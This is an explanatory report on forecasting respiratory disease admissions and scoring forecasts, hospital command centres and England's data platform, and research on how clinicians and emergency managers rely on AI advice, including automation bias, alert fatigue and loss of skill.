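interval score = interval width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allows, so α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better. If a team forecasts 100 to 160 admissions and the outcome is 190, its score is 60 + 10 × 30 = 360. A more cautious team that forecast 80 to 200 would score 120, the width of its interval.

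| 80% interval | Score if 150 patients arrive | Score if 190 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 160 | 60 | 360 |
| 80 to 200 | 120 | 120 |

The multiplier gives teams a reason to report what they believe. Raising the upper limit by one admission always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 10 whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The change therefore improves the average score only if the chance of exceeding the limit is more than 10%, and the best place for the limit is where that chance is exactly 10%. By the same reasoning, the best lower limit has a 10% chance of the outcome falling below it, which leaves 80% between the two limits.

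FluSight uses the weighted interval score, which averages the scores for all 11 intervals and the error of the median, after multiplying each interval score by α ÷ 2 (*Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, 2025). In the example, this reduces the interval score from 360 to 36, with 6 coming from the interval's width and 30 from the forecast missing by 30 admissions.

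*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the CDC's combined forecast with a baseline that roughly repeats last week's number. The scores below are for national admissions.

| Season | Combined forecast | Baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 80.8% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 90.7% |
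| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 91.7% |

The combined forecast was clearly better than the baseline in every season, but its prediction intervals were too narrow. An official who provides enough beds for the upper end of an interval will therefore run out more often than the stated probability implies.

Frutos and colleagues could not find a reliable way to improve combined forecasts by giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. A weighted average based on the previous four weeks scored 18% better than the simple median in 2024–25 but three and a half times worse in 2022–23. One very inaccurate forecast can shift an average much more than a median. Individual models' performance is just as changeable. The AI model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) went from 24th of 27 in one season to first of 36 in the next, though it came 11th on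 a relative score. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), Hines, Mathis and colleagues found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons, but the combined forecast was among the best every year.

The CDC warns that even the combined forecast may not predict rapid changes reliably, and this seems to have happened in December 2025. *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. That week was the peak of the season, when hospitals most needed the forecast, and a separate surveillance network recorded 13.3 admissions per 100,000 people. The same rate nationwide would mean about 45,000 admissions, well above that range, although the comparison is rough because the two systems count differently.

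### Why the latest numbers mislead

Forecasts start from recent counts, and the most recent counts are the least complete. In a made-up example, admissions rise by 20% a week, but some hospitals report late.

| | Three weeks ago | Two weeks ago | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 100 | 120 | 144 |
| Share reported so far | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Shown on the dashboard | 100 | 108 | 86 |

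Reporting delays can make a dashboard show a 20% fall in hospital admissions over the last week when they actually rose by 20%. If 86 admissions have been reported and an analyst knows that 60% of reports have usually arrived by this point, dividing 86 by 0.6 recovers the true figure of about 143. But if staff are on holiday and only 45% of reports have arrived, the dashboard will show about 65 admissions. Dividing by 0.6 then gives only 108, and the outbreak seems to have stopped growing.

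Incomplete hospital reporting causes a similar problem. In the first week of December 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals nationwide had sent complete flu data, and the share was also below 80% in 33 states. If the hospitals with missing data are mostly small and rural, the dashboard may show a steady statewide total while wards in one part of the state fill up. Admission counts also omit people who are ill but never go to hospital.

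Changes in testing can even make case counts fall while infections rise. If 1,000 patients have an infection and hospitals test 40% of them, the count is 400. If 1,500 have it a month later but hospitals test only 20%, the count falls to 300.

The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* shows how hard it can be to tell a real fall in disease from a fall in testing or reporting. The agency had expected the winter peak in COVID-19 admissions to be similar to the previous year's or higher. The peak was 2.0 per 100,000 people, less than half the previous year's 4.2. Immunity from a large summer wave, milder variants and the lack of a new variant that evades immunity could explain the difference, but so could less testing or reporting, and the CDC does not choose between these explanations. An official would want at least one source that does not depend on who gets tested,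 such as virus levels in wastewater.

### Forecasts built by AI

Late corrections also caused researchers to misjudge how well an AI system performed. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) presents a Google system, now called Empirical Research Assistance, in which a language model writes forecasting programs. The system tests each program on data from recent weeks and keeps modifying the most promising ones. On past data from the 2024–25 season, its forecasts of COVID-19 admissions scored 11% better than the CDC's combined forecast.

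*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) attributes almost all of the Google system's lead over the CDC's forecast to later corrections in the data. The Google system used the corrected counts, whereas the teams behind the CDC's forecast had only the incomplete counts available at the time. The two forecasts scored the same where hospitals later changed the latest count by 1% or less, but Google's scored 31% better where the count changed by more than a quarter. Matching the CDC's forecast was still an achievement, but officials forecasting in real time could not have had the corrected counts that gave Google its advantage.

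Google then entered a revised system in the live competitions, where forecasters cannot see later corrections to the data. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that in the 2025–26 season it matched or beat the CDC's combined forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. Bracher and Funk find this result convincing. Google Research (2026) discloses that the academic who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 is a consultant on the project, but there is little room for favouritism because teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes occur.

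One season is too little evidence that the lead will last, because rankings change so much. The larger gain may be the labour saved. Expert teams build most models by hand, so a system that writes its own models could produce forecasts for single counties or for a new disease that nobody has had time to model. Google's flu model is now one of the 53 in the CDC's combined forecast.

AI agents that warn of outbreaks also need live testing. One of them, *EpiGuard* (2026), detected the rise of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic infection of the gut, before the official notice, but the test covered only that outbreak and replayed historical counts.

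### Hospital command centres

A forecast of 190 admissions is useful only if staff can find beds for those patients. Some hospitals have set up command centres, where staff watch live data on beds, arrivals and delays and decide where to move patients. These centres are meant to show where patients are being held up across the hospital, whereas bedside risk scores assess one patient at a time.

The most careful evaluation is of the command centre at Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England. Its protocol, *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre*, described plans to measure safety and efficiency and to study how staff took up the system. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* used an interrupted time series to check whether the trend in outcomes changed after the centre opened, and compared Bradford with a hospital that had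 no such centre.

Mortality improved at Bradford, but it also improved at the comparison hospital, so something other than the command centre may have been responsible. When the researchers looked separately at the technology, they found no significant change in safety. Mortality changed by −0.5% after the displays arrived (confidence interval −1.3% to 0.3%) and by −0.3% after the centre became active (−1.0% to 0.4%). Related work found no improvement in patient flow either, which weakens the case further because the centre was supposed to make patients safer by improving flow.

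A small benefit remains possible, and results from one hospital cannot settle the question for all hospitals. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, a review, is much more favourable, but it relies on a handful of studies and on smaller systems. It includes a New York emergency department where the average stay fell from 6.7 to 4.8 hours after a new information system was introduced. That was a before-and-after comparison, which would have made Bradford look like a success too. Better awareness also does not free beds if patients who are ready to leave have nowhere to go.

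### England's national data platform

Governments are now trying to connect such data across whole countries. NHS England's Federated Data Platform links information from hospitals' separate systems. Palantir, an American company that also supplies armed forces, won the £330 million contract in 2023. Each NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, still controls its own data, according to BCS's *How the NHS new federated data platform*. Hospitals use the platform for tasks such as scheduling operations and checking waiting lists for people who no longer need treatment. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that 139 trusts were using it by June 2026.

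NHS England credits its Federated Data Platform with an average of 114 more inpatients treated in operating theatres every month at each participating trust (Say, 2024, *NHS England claims benefits from Federated Data Platform*). This figure cannot show what the platform contributed, because hospitals were under pressure to reduce waiting lists anyway and the trusts that joined early may have been better organised. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament that the team that develops the platform's products also chose the measures of the products' success (*NHS: Databases*, 2026).

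A study at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, provides better evidence because it estimates what would have happened without the platform. NHS England's *Measuring the impact* reports that the trust used its operating theatres 5.7% more in 2022 than researchers at Imperial College London estimated it otherwise would have. The gain is plausible, but it comes from one trust, depends on the estimate being right, and does not necessarily mean that patients were healthier.

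A team from Imperial is evaluating the whole programme under a £700,000 contract, about 0.2% of the value of Palantir's. Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026) gives 2029 as the expected date for the findings, six years after the main contract was signed. As more trusts join before then, fewer will remain for comparison. NHS England could have made the evaluation much stronger at little cost by introducing the platform to trusts in random order, as the Korean researchers are doing with their cardiac arrest software.

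### How scientific advice reaches ministers

The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) sets out how evidence should reach ministers in a national emergency. Ministers do not see the articles or percentiles themselves. Decisions across government take place in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR), where a situation cell condenses departments' reports into one shared overview, the national equivalent of a common operating picture.

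COBR can also call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together experts from inside and outside government. SAGE sends the situation cell a scientific report for the overview. It can write papers that set out possible scenarios, or the scientific advantages and drawbacks of different options. A separate policy cell combines these papers with legal and other advice, while economic advice comes through the Treasury. The government's chief scientific adviser usually explains the science to ministers in person.

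Suppose ministers are deciding whether to postpone planned surgery across England. The overview might show that admissions have fallen for a week. SAGE's report should add that a quarter of hospitals have not yet reported, so the fall may not be real. Its options paper could estimate how many beds each week of postponement would free, but ministers would have to weigh those beds against longer waits for surgery.

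Under the guidance, SAGE should state how many of its experts agree and why the others do not, as well as how uncertain its advice is and why. The adviser who attends COBR must be able to present the full range of views, including those from other disciplines. These requirements matter because people shorten the message at each step from hospital to minister, and a range of 14,200 to 53,300 can easily become "about 30,000".

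## How people use AI advice, and how it changes their judgement

Nurses, dispatchers and ministers who receive a warning or forecast from an AI system have to decide how much weight to give it. An accurate system helps only if they follow its advice when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly in doctors, usually with written cases or stored images, and much less in emergency managers or public officials.

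### How a team can do worse than its AI

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In a made-up example, an AI tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. The doctor using it rejects 15 of the correct answers, which is under-reliance, and accepts 6 of the 10 incorrect ones, which is over-reliance.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
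|---|---|---|
| AI right (90 cases) | 75 right | 15 wrong |
| AI wrong (10 cases) | 6 wrong | 4 right |

Together, the doctor and the AI get 79 cases right, 11 fewer than the AI alone. Even if the doctor had caught all ten of the AI's errors, they would have reached only 85. But if she would have got 70 right without help, the tool has still improved her performance considerably. So the same result can look like a success or a failure, depending on whether researchers compare the team with the doctor alone or the AI alone.

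If each rejected correct answer leads to a wrong decision and each caught error to a right one, then:

team accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

If an AI's accuracy is a, and a person rejects a share r of its correct answers and corrects a share c of its errors, the team does better than the AI alone only if c ÷ r is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). When the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. When it is right 95% of the time, the person has to be more than 19 times as likely.

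The formula counts every mistake equally, but in real decisions some mistakes do more harm than others. If the four errors the doctor caught would have killed patients, and the 15 correct answers she rejected led only to unnecessary blood tests, the team might be preferable to the AI alone despite scoring lower.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* gives enough detail to fill in the same table with real decisions. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered written questions, saw a language model's answers with their sources, and could then change their own answers. The counts below are calculated from the published figures.

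| | Physician right in the end | Physician wrong in the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Model wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians were right 70.8% of the time before they saw the model's advice and 82.6% of the time afterwards. The model alone was right 87.5% of the time. To match it, the physicians needed to be seven times as likely to correct one of its errors as to reject one of its correct answers, but they were about three times as likely.

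The physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer after seeing the model's right one in 61 decisions, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in 17. Those 17 errors may still deserve more attention, because they would not have happened without the tool.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Good tools make few mistakes, so researchers often plant errors to see how people respond. Sánchez's (2026) critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

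| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their ratings, and Sánchez points out that a 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore exaggerates how many mistakes such advice would cause in routine practice. It might also understate the risk from each error, because people who see many wrong suggestions may become suspicious.

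Physicians do not seem to defer to AI more than to human experts. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, with reasons, which may make errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases.

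Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, physicians who received the errors scored about 28 points lower on each, on average.

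Bad advice still misled physicians in the trial despite their training. The trial cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. Both groups also had AI advice, so some of the gap between them may reflect help that one group missed rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured accuracy without advice as a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

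*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

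This is encouraging, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The method also depends on the checking models not making the same error. They can probably recognise a planted mistake more easily than a natural one, because a natural mistake may come from a gap in the medical literature that all the models learned from.

### When the AI misses something

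People can also rely on a tool by assuming that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of automated systems in aviation and monitoring have both acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems the system failed to flag. When a tool monitors 30 patients, failing to warn may be the more dangerous error, because nothing on the screen prompts staff to check.

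Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers chose images with an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested whether an AI tool could reduce the harm from wrong advice by withholding its doubtful predictions. The study involved 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. On their own, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Inaccurate predictions made them significantly less accurate, and they both treated more patients who did not need it and failed to treat more patients who did. Withholding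 those predictions removed much of the harm, but clinicians then became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated.

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Undertreatment rose only among clinicians who had not used AI before, so people may learn with experience what a blank means. A ward display could help by making "no estimate" look quite different from a green icon.

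### Explanations, sources and confidence figures

Explanations, which might help people tell good AI advice from bad, have not consistently improved clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, 13 of which measured whether explanations improved performance. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

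Explanations affect clinicians differently depending on whether the advice is correct. In two of the studies, explanations increased clinicians' acceptance of correct advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered trust. But in three studies, clinicians given explanations were more easily misled by wrong advice than those without them. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

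Sánchez cautions that many explanations come from a second program that approximates the model's reasoning after the model has produced its answer. These explanations may not match what the model computed, and two such programs can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Clinicians can find such an explanation persuasive even though it gives them nothing to check.

How much AI advice helps may depend on how easy it is to check. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot. But if a language model proposes a rare diagnosis in three confidently worded paragraphs, checking it takes almost as much work as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests, as a hypothesis, that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. If so, an early warning score should be more useful when it lists the readings behind it, because a nurse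 can retake them in two minutes.

Links to sources should make checking easier, but the dermatology study shows that they also have a drawback. Physicians rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and what they did next differed greatly depending on their ratings.

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician at first wrong: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
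| Model wrong, physician at first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources were a useful guide overall. The model was right 93% of the time when physicians thought a source supported its answer and 66% of the time when they did not. The guide's failures were serious, although this finding rests on a small number of wrong answers. The ratings may also partly reflect how persuaded physicians already were, since a physician who finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously.

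A confidence figure would let doctors focus their checking on doubtful cases. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of such figures. In one, the figures improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the reported certainty was high, possibly because people stopped checking. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. The Swedish dispatchers followed high- and low-confidence recommendations about equally often, which suggests that people may not use the figure at all.

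One study in the review found that clinicians agreed more often with advice that told them what to do than with a neutral description of the same finding. A designer who wants people to think for themselves would choose the neutral description.

All these findings have major limitations. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used language models. In 12, the "AI" was a script written by the researchers.

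### Forming one's own view first

Many guidelines recommend that clinicians reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. The dermatology physicians did this but still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with the model's, and kept 61 of the 171 wrong answers that it could have corrected. Committing to an answer first may protect people from bad advice but also make them reluctant to accept good advice. The Kenyan clinicians who resisted changing a plan they had already explained to the patient had a similar problem.

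*AI Consilium* describes only one randomised trial, by Everett and colleagues, that tested both showing physicians the AI's opinion before they gave their own and showing it afterwards. Physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. The order may therefore matter less than the advice to think first implies. Recording one's own view first is still useful, because otherwise nobody can tell how often the AI changed it.

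Clinicians can change an AI's advice by telling it what they think. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning in the prompt. When the model saw the clinician's list of possible diagnoses, its own list had at least three items in common with it in 93.5% of simulations, up from 65.8% when it did not. An expert's reasoning made all 21 versions more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because they repeated what the expert had written. Misleading reasoning made 14 of them significantly worse.

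A doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may therefore get her own opinion back, only better worded. She would learn more by giving the model the findings alone and then comparing its answer with hers. Tools that review a completed plan in the background, such as the one in Kenya, cannot easily work from the findings alone, because the clinician's diagnosis is part of what they check.

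In emergencies there may be no time to form an independent view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes how clinicians responded to AI support in time-critical care. Twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations, but a surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real case. Participants had fewer concerns about a tool that only gathered and summarised information, which some expected to be fairly objective. That expectation could be risky, because a summary can mislead by leaving out a date or a drug.

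### Alert fatigue

A person who receives many false alarms may stop responding to true ones. The effect of a warning tool depends on both how many events it detects and how many of its alarms people act on:

share of events that get a response = sensitivity × share of true alarms that staff act on

False alarms can make a more sensitive tool less useful. Suppose 20 patients will deteriorate and a tool flags 16 of them. If staff act on 90% of its alarms, they reach about 14 of these patients. The hospital then lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 18, but the extra false alarms wear staff down until they act on only 60% of alarms and reach about 11 patients.

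False alarms can be very common. Sánchez cites a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Hundreds of hospitals had been using it before anyone tested it independently. Staff can learn from individual alerts that most are false, but they cannot see how many cases the model misses.

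Measured response rates are often low. Staff on the Korean wards reassessed or treated 48% of flagged patients within 24 hours, and the Kenyan clinicians fully followed 19.5% of red alerts in the randomised trial. A low rate does not prove fatigue, because people may ignore an alert when they already know about the problem, disagree with the alert or have no time. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers need to show that people respond less often as alerts accumulate.

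Software for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, draws a box around possible polyps on the live video. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, researchers in Montreal compared 1,700 examinations by their place in the doctor's day. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | First three examinations of the day | Later examinations |
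|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The software's benefit of about ten percentage points had disappeared by the fourth examination. Ordinary tiredness does not explain this well, because doctors without the software did as well later in the day as earlier. Alert fatigue is the likely explanation, but the researchers did not observe it directly because they did not count how many boxes the doctors ignored. The benefit of a ward alarm could fade in a similar way over a nurse's twelve-hour shift, but this would need to be measured.

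### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool might get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) examines in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The study looked only at examinations without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

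The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have become less attentive without software to help them.

But the study did not randomise doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in the detection rate. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. That should have raised the rate, so it probably does not explain the fall. Other differences could have lowered the rate. It is unclear how the centres selected all the later patients, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. It is also uncertain whether patients were worse off, because doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

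Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
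|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well after they stopped using it as before they started. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed at any stage. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large but does not rule out a smaller one.

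The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Norwegian study left out growths smaller than 5 mm, where a loss of attention might show first. Its experienced doctors also got no benefit from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Kudo, Ide and colleagues put AI in half the examination rooms of a Japanese hospital for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The study was not randomised, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may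 also have differed, despite the researchers' matching.

Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. In an American survey reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Beginners may instead never acquire the skill. The same article describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. A trainee nurse on a ward where software monitors patients for deterioration might likewise learn less about spotting it, though nobody seems to have tested this. Emergency managers have even fewer chances to practise, since a county may go years between major floods.

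### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference on this question, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved making decisions. They tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

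Most of those experiments predate modern language models, so the average is out of date, but the pattern has held up well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it. *AI Consilium* reports that in the 2025 trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues' 2026 trial had the same result, whichever order the advice came in.

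The comparison with unassisted doctors has changed. Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but he counts only one randomised trial of it, which tested GPT-4 with 50 physicians. Its confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. His review also excluded preprints. The trial by Everett and colleagues and the dermatology study both show clear gains in diagnosis for doctors with AI. They are better evidence about current tools than the null result from the 2024 GPT-4 trial.

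The evidence of benefit is much stronger for image reading. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the screen-reading workload was 44% lower. The trial had no arm in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists added anything to the software's accuracy.

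As models improve, it gets harder to raise accuracy by overruling them. The dermatology system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly when it used GPT-5 instead of the weaker model that the physicians had used. To improve on that, a physician would have to be more than 13 times as likely to correct an error as to reject a right answer.

These comparisons favour the AI in one respect, because in a written case the doctor and the model have the same information. In practice, a nurse can also see that the patient is grey and sweating, and a dispatcher can hear a baby crying. People are most likely to improve on an accurate tool when they overrule it because of information it didn't have, and least likely when they weigh the same facts differently. A hospital could ask staff to record which of these reasons they had for each override, then check how often each kind proved correct.

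### What clinicians and emergency managers say about trust

Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at an American hospital group in early 2025 for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The clinicians' trust in AI decision support depended heavily on how ill the patient was.

| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI |
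|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

Clinicians thus trusted AI least for the patients who could benefit most from a timely warning. Their caution may be reasonable, because errors also have the most serious consequences for these patients. Nearly four in five agreed that over-reliance could harm patients. The sample was a small group of volunteers, and only 39% had used AI in their clinical work, so most were describing how they expected to feel about it.

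Surveys of trust in medical AI are hard to combine. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. One of the studies found that clinicians trusted AI less as their mental workload increased. If this holds generally, people may rely less on a tool just when they are too busy to notice things for themselves.

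People's stated trust in AI predicts some of their behaviour. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less often. None of the 45 studies tested whether those attitudes affected how well clinicians performed. More trust is not necessarily better, since a clinician who trusts a tool completely will follow all its errors.

American emergency managers are similarly cautious. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on workshops, reports that most were wary of bias, over-reliance and systems that do not show how they reach a result. They insisted that AI should supplement human judgement when lives are at stake. The Markle Foundation's *AIDE Report* (2026) describes AI as a way to improve decisions "while keeping humans in the loop". Jeremy Greenberg, a senior adviser for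 Aspen Digital, one of the foundation's partners, told StateScoop that adoption must rest on trust in how people use the tools and where human judgement is still needed.

These are statements of principle, and the experiments with radiologists and physicians show that principles may do little to protect people from a wrong suggestion. Almost nobody has run such experiments with emergency managers. The trials with Danish and Swedish dispatchers come closest, but both concerned a single decision about one call or one ambulance. Emergency managers also have little basis for trusting AI products because, as Jensen and colleagues note, they buy them with little standardised information about their performance.

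Emergency managers may be more vulnerable to automation bias than doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that this bias is stronger when an AI's output is harder to check. A doctor can examine the patient again, but a county manager cannot easily inspect 400 buildings on a damage map. Disasters are also rare, so managers have few chances to learn where a tool tends to go wrong.

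A training exercise could test this at modest cost, because emergency operations centres often rehearse floods anyway. Researchers could randomly give some teams a correct AI summary, others a summary that wrongly lists a bridge as open, and the rest only the original reports. They would record where each team sent its buses, and pause the exercise to ask what the team believed about the bridge. If the two groups with summaries performed differently, researchers could use the teams without one to tell how much the error had done harm and how much the correct summary had helped.

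## Which decisions stay with people, and what the rules require

People who use an accurate AI tool often do worse than the tool alone, so a rule that a person must always make the final decision needs justification. Researchers disagree about which decisions such a rule should cover.

### Three views on dividing the work

The oldest view is that each task should go to the person or machine that does it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts compared their strengths in 1951. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies, uses an updated version that considers AI separately from other machines. In a flood, software would sort the posts and the emergency manager would negotiate for buses. One advantage of this approach is that tests can show who does a task better, but the results change as models improve. Tasks also affect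 each other. A manager who no longer reads any incoming reports may be slower to notice that a summary of them is wrong.

For this reason, other researchers treat people and software as one team whose roles shift. Software might sort posts while staff check a sample. If the phone network then fails and posts stop arriving, staff go back to collecting reports by radio. This arrangement works only if staff can see what the software is doing and redirect it, and if they have practised the work they may have to take over. It can also be unclear afterwards who was responsible for what.

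A third group would leave value judgements, such as which group of people to rescue first, to people, however accurate the software is. Anyone can check a forecast of the river's height the next day, but later events can't show whether a value judgement was right.

Critics of this view can point out that people judge inconsistently, especially when they are tired. Elected officials could debate a rule in public, write it down and let software apply it the same way every time. People would still make the value judgement, only earlier. But the software may apply the rule in a situation the officials did not foresee.

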